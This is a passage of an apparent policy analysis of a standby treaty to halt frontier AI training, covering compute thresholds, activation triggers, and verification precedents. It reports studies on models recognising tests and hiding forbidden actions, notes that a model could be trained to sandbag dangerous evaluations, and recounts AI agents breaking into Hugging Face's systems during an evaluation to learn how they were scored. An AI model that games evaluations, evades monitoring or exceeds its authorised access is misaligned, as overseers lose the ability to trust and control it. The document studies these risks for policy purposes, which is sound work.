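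A limit might also slow the progress that would make it obsolete. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to innovations that work better at larger scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times more efficient than an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If such gains depend on ever-larger training runs, developers who can't exceed 10²⁴ FLOP will miss many of them.

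*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar argument but adds that developers under a lasting limit might design algorithms specifically for small runs. The MIT result also depends on extrapolating from experiments of at most 10¹⁸ FLOP to runs of 10²³ FLOP. A standby treaty wouldn't limit the scale of training until it was activated, so this slowing effect would not apply before then.

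*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, reviews the published estimates of the yearly gain, which run from 1.1 to 300 times. It offers a guess of 10 times, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Over three years, that interval compounds to a total gain of 8 to 125,000 times. Negotiators can be fairly sure that a fixed limit will become too loose, but they have no reliable way to calculate today what it should be in three years.

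### Capability that training compute misses

For years, developers improved their leading models mostly by using more training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller base model. More training compute therefore doesn't always produce a more capable model, even at the same company within the same year.

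Reinforcement learning makes training computation harder to count. The model typically produces many attempts at a problem, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take much of the computation. The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training but doesn't say whether the total includes the computation used to produce attempts. If it doesn't, the limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training could permit far more than its drafters intended.

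A developer can also use a strong model to write training material for a smaller one. This is called distillation when the smaller model learns to imitate the stronger one. Epoch AI describes an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute. The draft doesn't clearly count the compute used to generate the material, although it includes data generation among the methods that its technical body controls. By contrast, an explanatory recital in the EU's AI Act explicitly counts synthetic data generation toward total training compute.

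The definition doesn't cover the compute used to run a finished model (inference compute). Reasoning models often perform better when given longer to work on a problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute in training. If this trade-off also works in reverse, a developer could stay below the training limit and recover some of the lost capability by running the model for longer.

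AI systems that do AI research could make the number outdated even sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that AI may automate algorithm improvement relatively early because it is intellectual work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that this effect may be constrained, because a leap in algorithms may bring little benefit until developers have enough compute to use it. These arguments don't establish how quickly a limit would become outdated, but they suggest that past rates of progress are a poor guide once AI does much of the research.

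Drafters could close some of these gaps by counting every operation that contributes to a model's parameters, including those used for attempts and for generating data. This would make the count harder to check, since the strong model that generated the data may have run months earlier in another country. The count still wouldn't cover inference, which would need its own limit.

### Tests, purposes, techniques and hardware

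Capability tests measure what a model can do, which compute only approximates. But a finished model can be tested only after training, when the dangerous system may already exist, and testers can miss skills they didn't think to look for. Ho and colleagues also note that most benchmarks become too easy within years or even months. A developer could dispute a bad result or train its model to do poorly on the dangerous questions, and a rival government could claim that the test was too lenient. The MIRI draft sensibly uses capabilities as a second check by letting the technical body pause an approved run if monitoring reveals worrying behaviour.

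A treaty could instead ban training for a particular purpose. Miotti would explicitly prohibit human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of the compute used. But it is hard to prove what a training run is for. A company training a general-purpose model can truthfully say that it wants a better assistant, and its government can defend it on that basis. The MIRI draft avoids this argument for large runs by presuming that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to create superintelligence. For small runs, a ban based on purpose would help mainly when documents or witnesses revealed the aim.

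An agreement could list the training methods it bans or the ones it permits. A list of banned methods would miss any method invented later. The MIRI draft's list of permitted methods, which applies to runs above 10²² FLOP, blocks new methods by default, including harmless ones. It doesn't cover runs below that level, and it would handle improvements in data badly, because a technical body can approve a way of filtering text more easily than it can judge every dataset. Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for much of the recent progress. Companies would also contest refusals and object to showing inspectors their code. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* has no such list in its article on training, and it allows a reported run to go ahead if the agency doesn't respond within 30 days.

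Hardware limits restrict what a machine can do, whatever its owner intends. A treaty could cap cluster sizes, annual chip production or the speed of connections between chips. Slow connections allow a company to run existing models but not to train large ones, at least with the algorithms of 2025. A better method of training across distant clusters would weaken that limit, and hardware limits alone don't address more efficient algorithms. Cloud companies and scientists would contest hardware limits because no sharp line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. For example, an owner of 20 H100-equivalents who only runs weather models would still have a covered cluster.

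These approaches fail in different circumstances, so a treaty could use several of them to support a main ban based on compute.

### How other rules stay current

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing serious risks and reporting incidents. The developer can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on a model trained with less compute if there are other grounds. The threshold is therefore a starting point for a decision about a particular model, so a badly chosen number does less harm.

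The Commission may amend the threshold by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, a period they can extend to six. The Act mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. In late 2026, the presumption apparently still began at 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs. Training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a fixed threshold covers more and more companies, and those companies have reason to ask for a higher one.

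A halt could copy the legal technique, but it would lack the EU's established executive, the Commission, and courts that can enforce the Commission's decisions. The EU's threshold also triggers paperwork and precautions, whereas a halt's threshold would determine whether a project worth billions of dollars could continue.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's basic definition of a chemical weapon depends on the chemical's intended use. All toxic chemicals and their precursors are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities fit that purpose. A newly invented poison is therefore illegal as a weapon from the start. Separate lists, called schedules, identify chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A change to a schedule passes if the treaty's Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects,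 the conference of all parties decides.

The parties first added to these lists after the 2018 Novichok nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed additions that October, and Russia later proposed its own. The conference adopted both proposals, in revised form, in November 2019, and the additions took effect in June 2020, about 20 months after the first proposal. The delay was tolerable because using Novichok as a weapon was already illegal. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about twentyfold in the same 20 months.

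The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a procedure better suited to a numerical limit. Parties can adjust the permitted amounts of substances that the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus but may, as a last resort, decide by a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both developing and industrialized countries. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

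The original text required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs (chemicals common in refrigerators and spray cans) by the end of the century. In 1990 the parties used this procedure to agree to end that use by 2000, and in 1992 they used it again to move the date to 1996. Adding a new substance, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties needed one in 2016 to cover HFCs, which industry had adopted to replace ozone-depleting chemicals.

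A halt treaty could combine the Montreal Protocol's procedure for adjusting numbers with the Chemical Weapons Convention's method for covering new inventions. If the treaty defined covered training broadly enough to include future methods, it would apply to whatever replaced today's techniques without having to be ratified again. But governments may accept a broad definition only if they trust the body that applies it, and a permitted purpose is much harder to establish for AI training than for a chemical with known industrial uses.

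### What negotiators can fix

Negotiators can settle the structure of the definition long before they know the right numbers.

| Layer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| What counts as a training run, including staged runs and runs in progress | Fix in the main text |
| Ban on building superintelligence by any method | Fix in the main text |
| Which operations count, and how to convert number formats | Fix the principle; put the details in an annex |
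| FLOP thresholds | Fix starting numbers and an automatic decline, with an adjustment procedure |
| Size of a covered cluster | Fix a starting number, with an adjustment procedure |
| Permitted techniques | Let a technical body maintain the list |
| Running existing models | Leave mostly outside the ban, but require a review before activation and at fixed intervals |

Without the automatic decline, a deadlock would leave the old number in place. Consider thresholds that fall threefold each year unless the parties agree otherwise. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the limit after three years is 8 times too loose, compared with 216 times for a fixed number. If algorithms don't improve at all, it is 27 times stricter than necessary. The extra strictness would not directly affect developers before activation, but it might make a government more reluctant to activate the halt.

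A threshold that declines automatically can't account for sudden discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. The treaty would therefore still need an emergency power to lower the threshold, with the protection against a single veto discussed earlier. The technical body could also publish updated numbers every six months during the standby period, so that the latest ones would apply at activation without a new negotiation.

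If the main limit fell by a factor of three each year, it would reach 10²² FLOP in just over four years. At that level, unmonitored clusters could exceed it in about two weeks. Negotiators should make that date the treaty's deadline for agreeing on smaller covered clusters, tighter hardware limits or controls on research. If the parties missed it, inspectors would have little chance of enforcing the limit.

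## What should activate the halt: a rule, a vote or an appointed body?

A definition of covered training has no effect until the duty to stop begins. The MIRI draft has no trigger for negotiators to adapt, but they can choose from three basic designs. An automatic trigger starts the halt when a measurement reaches an agreed level. A discretionary trigger lets governments decide at the time, and a delegated trigger lets an official or expert body decide. Governments have used versions of all three in other fields, but none of these precedents required the United States or China to give up a possible military advantage.

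### A measured shortage of oil

Industrial countries designed something close to an automatic trigger after the oil crisis of 1973–74. During that crisis they could act together only if all of them agreed, so a single country could block a response. The *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2018), a 1974 treaty in its latest amended form, set up a system for sharing oil in an emergency and put the International Energy Agency (IEA) in charge of it. Members must hold emergency reserves and always have a plan ready for cutting consumption. They have to ration and share oil only once the system is activated, so this is a standby agreement in the same sense as a standby halt.

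If the group loses, or can reasonably expect to lose, oil supplies equal to at least 7 percent of its normal consumption, every member must cut its consumption by 7 percent and share the available oil. If the loss reaches 12 percent, the required cut rises to 10 percent. A separate rule helps a single member whose own loss exceeds 7 percent.

The IEA's staff (the Secretariat) first determine that the loss has occurred or is likely. Member governments then review the finding in 48-hour steps, and the measures go ahead unless a large majority votes to stop them. According to the IEA's history of the system, blocking activation in the mid-1990s took about three-quarters of the members, with at least 60 percent of the votes, so the United States could not do it alone. The full procedure could take 24 days, although the members could shorten it by unanimous agreement.

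The 7 percent is measured against average consumption over four recent quarters, so the threshold adjusts as oil consumption changes. A moving baseline like this would be hard to use for an AI halt, because it works for a sudden loss, while the danger from AI may come from steady growth. A rule that compared each new model with the best models of the previous year might never activate, however capable the models became.

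The IEA apparently never activated the sharing rule. It came closest in 1979, after the revolution in Iran stopped most Iranian exports. The group's loss stayed below 7 percent, but Sweden's exceeded that level and Sweden asked for activation. The board found too little support and sent the matter back to the Secretariat, which attributed the shortage to a severe winter, lower Soviet deliveries, price controls and technical problems. The following year, the agency's director wrote that the rule did not cover normal market fluctuations, strikes or shortages that would soon end, so applying the numerical rule also required judgement.

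The 1979 crisis also did severe economic damage without reaching the general trigger, because the harm came largely through prices, which doubled within the year. The members responded with a joint target for reducing demand, but it was not binding and assigned no share to any country. The IEA's history concludes that this made the target much less effective.

Since then, members have relied on releasing oil from their reserves, deciding case by case. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six such actions from 1991 to 2026 and no use of the sharing rule. A slide from the IEA (2019) describes its approach to stock releases as "Not trigger happy" and notes that lost oil is not the only measure of a disruption's severity.

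The largest release followed the near closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. Argus Media reported that early in the crisis the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, called the disruption temporary and saw no need for joint action. On 11 March, a day after an extraordinary meeting, all 32 members agreed to release 400 million barrels, according to the IEA. By then, Gulf producers had cut output by at least 10 million barrels a day (Oil & Gas Journal, 2026). Whether the loss met the 7 percent test depends on how much of it fell on IEA members. The IEA (2026) called the disruption the largest in the history of the oil market, and governments chose to sell reserves rather than ration consumption.

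This record weakens the case for an automatic trigger, but the rule may still have been useful. Members could act within a day in 2026 because the same treaty had obliged them to hold reserves for decades. They also had similar interests, since every oil importer gains when the others release stocks. With an AI halt, the government with the leading developer would lose most from activation, so a discretionary decision would be much harder to reach.

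### Governments that vote

The UN Security Council is the best-known example of a discretionary trigger. Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists, and it can then impose sanctions or authorise force. The Charter does not define "a threat to the peace". A decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it.

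The UN Security Council can act quickly when no permanent member objects. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, 2 August 1990, and imposed sanctions four days later. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eleven members voted for a resolution demanding withdrawal, but Russia vetoed it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions or force.

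A halt under a similar rule would have the same weakness, but worse, because the dangerous model would probably belong to an American or Chinese company, whose government would have a veto. The other government might also vote for a halt mainly because it was behind, and everyone would know this. Since 2022, the UN General Assembly has met within ten working days of each veto to debate it, which puts some pressure on the vetoing state to explain itself. A halt treaty could also require a public explanation, but this would not stop the training.

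A vote lets governments respond to a danger nobody listed in advance. An open-ended power to activate the halt is therefore worth having alongside any other trigger. Members of the oil treaty, for example, can unanimously adopt emergency measures that the text doesn't mention.

### One official's declaration

Under the International Health Regulations of 2005, the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) alone decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", the WHO's most serious alarm. The event must be extraordinary, endanger other countries through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated response. The Director-General consults the affected state and a committee of experts, but neither can veto the decision.

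Between 2009 and 2024, Directors-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) declared eight emergencies, and critics accused them of both overreacting and acting too late. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than many had feared, and critics said that WHO had exaggerated it. Guinea reported its Ebola outbreak in March 2014, but WHO didn't declare an emergency until 8 August, after more than 900 people had died. In January 2020, the experts were divided over Covid-19, and the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, waited a week before declaring an emergency. In July 2022, he declared one over mpox although his advisers opposed it by nine to six.

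A single official can therefore overrule a hesitant committee, but delegating the decision does not ensure that it is made quickly or that governments respond. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue non-binding recommendations, and many governments did little about Covid-19 until March 2020. States probably accepted such a powerful official because the declaration obliges them to do so little. They would need to trust an official far more if that official could stop the largest AI projects.

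The MIRI draft gives the technical body a modest version of this power. The body can pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour until it considers the run safe. Scher and colleagues extend the power to a "class of training runs", without limiting how broad a class may be. In a standby treaty, the body could perhaps define the class as every run above the main compute limit and so begin a halt by itself. Negotiators should decide whether they want this, because a government that discovered it later would feel deceived.

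As drafted, the power is limited because the government whose company received the order could veto it in the Council the same day. The body's head also serves a four-year term that the Council can renew once, so a head who wants a second term has a reason not to offend either government. A single longer term would remove that reason, and a two-week delay before a veto took effect would give the order time to work.

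### Sanctions that returned by default

Under the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a single participant could start the return of UN sanctions, and the Security Council had to vote to stop it. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief, and the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. If a participant notified the Council of serious non-performance, the old sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep the relief in place (UN News, 2025). A permanent member could veto that vote, so the veto, which usually prevents sanctions, could only help to restore them.

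France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four Security Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also failed, and the 30 days expired on 27 September, so the procedure worked as designed.

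Russia and China denied that the mechanism had worked legally. According to Security Council Report (2025), a research group that follows the Council, they and Iran objected in early September that the three European governments had aligned themselves with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, had kept some national sanctions on Iran, and had allegedly failed to try all the available remedies first. In the *Letter dated 18 October 2025*, the Chinese, Iranian and Russian representatives at the UN argued that the Europeans therefore had no standing to use the mechanism (Fu, Iravani and Polyanskiy, 2025). They added that Resolution 2231 had expired, which ended the Council's consideration of the issue.

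Britain replied that the mechanism required only a notification from a participant that believed there was a serious breach, and the text supports the Europeans on this point. The objection that the Europeans lacked standing is more serious, and a similar one succeeded in 2020, when the United States tried to restore the sanctions two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the fifteen Council members rejected its claim to be a participant, and most governments ignored the attempt.

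The dispute was still open in December 2025, when Russia and China again called the return of sanctions invalid (Iran International, *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*, 2025). In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), Iran had also called the UN staff's part in restoring the sanctions "null and void".

Sanctions can still hurt when two major powers ignore them, but a halt that Beijing or Washington did not recognise would fail at once. A government that wanted to continue training could argue, for instance, that its accuser had broken the treaty first or skipped a consultation. A treaty under which notice triggers the halt should therefore state exactly who may give that notice, and should require parties to stop training while they argue about earlier conduct.

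Another problem with the reversed vote is that if either government could activate the halt alone, the one behind in AI could freeze its rival's lead whenever it liked. Few leaders would sign such a treaty unless the freeze were short or each government could use the power only rarely.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

Whoever decides, the trigger can fail in two ways. It can miss a real danger, or it can start a halt when there is none. The expected loss in a year is

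p(1 − d)M + (1 − p)fH

where p is the chance that a real danger arises that year, d is the chance that the trigger detects it, and M is the harm if it doesn't. The chance of a false alarm in a year without danger is f, and H is the cost of a needless halt.

In this invented example, the chance of real danger is 5 percent a year and a needless halt causes a loss of 20 units. A sensitive rule detects 90 percent of dangers but gives a false alarm in 30 percent of safe years. A cautious rule detects 60 percent of dangers and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of safe years. If a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000 units, the sensitive rule's expected loss is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 0.3 × 20 = 10.7. The table gives the other results, with two extreme policies for comparison.

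| Policy | Expected loss if a missed danger costs 1,000 | Expected loss if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive rule | 10.7 | 6.2 |
| Cautious rule | 20.4 | 2.4 |
| Never halt | 50 | 5 |
| Halt every year | 19 | 19 |

The sensitive rule is better than the cautious rule if a missed danger does more than about 355 units of harm, and worse if it does less. At 100 units, the sensitive rule is worse than having no halt. At 1,000 units, stopping immediately and permanently is slightly better than the cautious rule. This is roughly the position of people who reject a standby halt because they want a halt now.

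Governments cannot agree on how sensitive the trigger should be without some agreement on how bad the danger is. A government that expects human extinction would choose a different rule from one that expects a few serious accidents, even if both had the same evidence about AI models.

The formula also treats each year separately, although false alarms affect what happens later. Under the sensitive rule, about 86 percent of halts would be needless, and a needless halt would occur every three and a half years on average, so some governments would stop complying. If they ignored half of all activations, the sensitive rule would detect only 45 percent of dangers in practice, and its expected loss at 1,000 units would rise to about 30, compared with 20 for the cautious rule. The sensitive rule remains better only if governments obey it at least three-quarters of the time (assuming that they always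 obey the cautious rule).

### Is there anything to measure?

An automatic trigger for AI needs a quantity that both sides can observe, that developers can't easily manipulate, and that reaches the agreed level before the danger is out of control. Training compute is fairly easy to observe, but as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces more capable models. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but they have a different problem.

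METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours. If a treaty had set the trigger at 40 hours, this test could not have shown whether a model had crossed it. METR could write longer tasks, but finding out how long they take skilled people is slow and expensive, and models keep improving in the meantime.

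Models can also recognise tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which from real-world use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and a human comparison group 0.92. Recognising a test does not prove that a model will behave differently in it, but Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found that models took fewer hidden forbidden actions when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. A trigger based on observed behaviour could therefore miss the systems that most need stopping.

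The oil trigger was easier to apply than an AI trigger would be. Its data came from companies and governments, and a country short of oil had a strong reason to report its loss. For AI, the developers hold the best evidence, and they would have a reason to withhold it because the halt would stop their work.

AI companies have tried setting triggers for themselves. In an earlier safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in the version that took effect in February 2026. The company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

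OpenAI's April 2025 framework called for a halt to further development at the Critical level, its highest level of dangerous capability, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. It restricted the full cyber functions to a small group of testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). OpenAI can reasonably say that its framework always allowed it to continue with safeguards, but it judged whether those safeguards were adequate while wanting to release the model.

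These cases are only partial evidence about a treaty. Anthropic abandoned its pledge because competitors might not stop, and a treaty would require them to. But a government can also reinterpret a threshold once it becomes inconvenient, especially if the required response is as flexible as "adequate safeguards".

### The Hugging Face incident under each design

A more concrete test is an incident in July 2026, when AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. In its August 2026 investigation, METR found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

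The table assumes that a standby treaty was in force, that its automatic trigger covered any unauthorised intrusion by an AI system, and that OpenAI had to report any such intrusion immediately. It uses the IEA's 24-day procedure for the automatic design.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Automatic trigger | Vote by governments | Appointed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Event occurs, but no finding | No meeting | No report to act on |
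| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | Still no finding, because the source is uncertain | Could meet, with little to decide | Could question developers |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | Staff make a finding | Could vote on a halt | Could order a pause that day |
| 13 August | The 24 days end | Duty to stop applies by this date | Depends on Washington and Beijing | Could extend or lift the pause |
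| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | Halt already in force | Has independent evidence for the first time | Could review its decision |

Whether the design used a rule, a vote or an appointed body, nobody could have activated the halt with much confidence before 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A more dangerous system might have done irreversible harm in that time. In the first days, the choice of trigger therefore matters less than how quickly someone identifies the source of the attack.

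A vote would probably have produced nothing in July. American officials would have had to stop their own country's leading companies on the basis of one company's preliminary conclusion, while Chinese officials would have had an interest in letting them do so. The two governments did not announce even an incident channel until September. An appointed body could have acted first, but it would have relied on OpenAI's account until the outside investigators finished.

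Whether a halt would have been the right response is also debatable. People worried about loss of control would argue for one because hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had authorised, while those less worried would say that one company's badly contained test gave other developers no reason to stop training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, a much smaller step than a global halt.

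The MIRI draft's power to order a pause also has a gap, because it covers only training runs and the agents in this incident were taking part in an evaluation. The technical body could have stopped OpenAI from training a successor but not from repeating the test. A standby treaty should let the body pause tests and internal use of the model involved, even if the halt itself covers only training.

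### A short pause before a long halt

Amendments to the health regulations that WHO's members agreed, in effect since September 2025, added a "pandemic emergency" as a higher level of alarm above the existing declaration. An AI halt could also have two levels. An appointed body could order a short pause on incomplete evidence, and the pause could become a full halt only after a review.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the sensitive rule activates only a 30-day pause, and a needless pause causes a loss of 2 units. A review then clears every false alarm but wrongly dismisses one real danger in five. The expected loss is about 14.6 units if a missed danger causes a loss of 1,000, and 2.0 if it causes a loss of 100, compared with 20.4 and 2.4 under the cautious rule. Two governments whose estimates of the harm from a missed danger differ tenfold could therefore both prefer this arrangement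 to the cautious rule, although the more worried one would still prefer an immediate full halt. The result depends on 30 days being long enough for a competent review, which is doubtful if investigators need five weeks, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

The hardest question is what happens when the thirty-day pause ends, because the default again decides who has leverage. If the pause lapses without joint approval, either Washington or Beijing can end it. If it continues until both lift it, the weaker developer will be tempted to prolong it to hold back the stronger one. A compromise would let either government extend the pause once, for perhaps sixty days, and not again within a year. Anything longer would require both to agree.

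Negotiators could settle most of this now. They can name the body, set the deadlines, limit the extensions and delay the veto, because none of these depends on which capability turns out to be dangerous. An annex could list the events that justify a pause, with a general clause for unforeseen ones. Negotiators should wait to add a capability score until there is a test that works at the relevant level and that models can't easily recognise.

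The parties should also rehearse the procedure. Since 2002, the IEA has run emergency exercises in which officials work through hypothetical disruptions. A similar exercise with a fictional AI incident could show, before a real crisis, whether American and Chinese officials agree on when the thirty days begin.

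## Must verification be agreed before the treaty enters into force?

Once a halt begins, each government will want proof that the others have stopped. Before the treaty enters into force, negotiators could agree on how to get this proof, or they could agree only on the ban and add inspections later. Some earlier arms treaties took the first approach and others took the second.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Verification |
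|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | December 1987 | June 1988 | Detailed protocol signed with the treaty |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | April 1997 | Detailed annex, then four years of preparation |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not in force | Monitoring network mostly built anyway |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | July 1968 | March 1970 | Model inspection agreement in 1971, stronger protocol in 1997 |
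| Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | March 1975 | None; talks on a protocol failed in 2001 |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | December 1990 | Usable protocol signed in June 1990 |

### Treaties that settled it first

The INF Treaty eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two governments signed it along with an inspection protocol and lists of their missiles and bases. The United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, and inspectors began checking the lists on 1 July, a month after the treaty took effect. By mid-1991, the two sides had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. Scher and colleagues note that the treaty let inspectors monitor designated former missile plants for thirteen years, weigh large vehicles leaving the plants and x-ray some of them. The United States withdrew in 2019 over a missile that it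 said Russia had tested after these inspections ended.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a long annex on inspections, which governments tested at chemical plants and military sites during the negotiations. After signature, a preparatory commission spent four years writing procedures and training inspectors. By July 2023, the inspectorate had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile members had declared. But even a well-prepared inspectorate can miss what a state doesn't declare. Syria joined in 2013, and the inspectorate's investigators later blamed its air force for further chemical attacks.

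The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest precedent for a standby halt. It can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and some of them, including the United States and China, haven't. The signatories still built a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. More than 300 of the network's 337 planned stations and laboratories are ready. On-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force, but inspectors have practised them in large field exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

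### Treaties that left it for later

The NPT required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under agreements that were to take effect within 18 months of the start of negotiations. The IAEA already existed and soon had a model agreement, but its inspections focused on the nuclear material that states declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme despite regular visits. In 1997 the IAEA therefore approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. About 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

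The deadline also failed in the important case of North Korea. The country joined the treaty in December 1985, but its inspection agreement took effect only in April 1992. Inspectors soon found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, and in 1993 it announced that it would withdraw.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Each side could estimate the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, but it needed data on the local rock and on a few known explosions to interpret the waves. Under the 1974 text, the two sides would exchange this data only when they ratified the treaty. Ratification stalled, and in the 1980s American officials accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists thought the officials were misreading the signals, because seismic waves travel more efficiently through the rock at the main Soviet site than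 in Nevada. In 1988 each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which led to the 1990 protocol. The treaty entered into force about seven weeks after the last Soviet test.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. After joining, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which Russia acknowledged in 1992. Negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995 and produced a draft of about 200 pages. In July 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the talks collapsed, and half a century after the treaty entered into force it still had no inspectorate.

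### Why later additions succeed or fail

The NPT's verification succeeded as far as it did because the treaty already required inspections and named an experienced agency to carry them out. The discovery in Iraq then showed governments what was missing. For the test ban, a joint experiment gave both sides evidence about a method they had argued over for years, and relations between them were improving. Negotiators on biological weapons had no inspection requirement to build on and no agreed method, and one government could stop the talks.

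These six treaties are a poor basis for a general rule, because governments chose when to settle verification for reasons that also affected the results. In 1972 many officials thought that biological weapons had little military value and that inspectors could not reliably find them. Both beliefs made it easier to omit inspections, and the second also made it harder to add them later. The political scientist Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that the choice also depends on domestic upheaval and on what rivals had expected of each other. In this account, states that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on intensive inspections.

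The table also leaves out treaties that were never concluded because negotiators insisted on verification. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on all nuclear tests. By 1963 Washington wanted seven on-site inspections a year and Moscow offered three. They settled for a treaty that still allowed underground tests, and a treaty banning all tests did not open for signature until 1996.

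The record suggests that a treaty can leave verification methods for later if it already obliges its parties to accept inspection and names a body to develop the methods. A bare promise to negotiate verification is much weaker, particularly when every party can block the result.

### Transparency and security

Governments often refuse inspections even when they want the agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle is a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but the same information may help a rival attack or outcompete it.

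In their model, one state can secretly build weapons and another tries to detect this. A deal without inspectors can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

if we ignore the model's discount for future gains. Here λ is the chance that an attempt to build the weapons succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The attempt costs k, and success is worth G more than being caught and punished. S is what the two states save by having a deal, which is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The left side is the reward that a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

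Suppose, using invented numbers, that λ is 20 percent, k is 1, G is 60 and S is 25. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 60 − 1 = 11. If satellites and spies detect only 10 percent of attempts, the expected loss is 7, so the state cheats. If inspectors raise detection to 50 percent, the expected loss is 15, so the state complies.

However, inspectors may also learn where the inspected state is vulnerable. Suppose the deal is worth 55 to the monitoring state, which expects only 40 from a conflict. If the inspections reveal enough to raise the value of a conflict to 60, the monitoring state does better by breaking the deal. The other state can foresee this and will keep the inspectors out.

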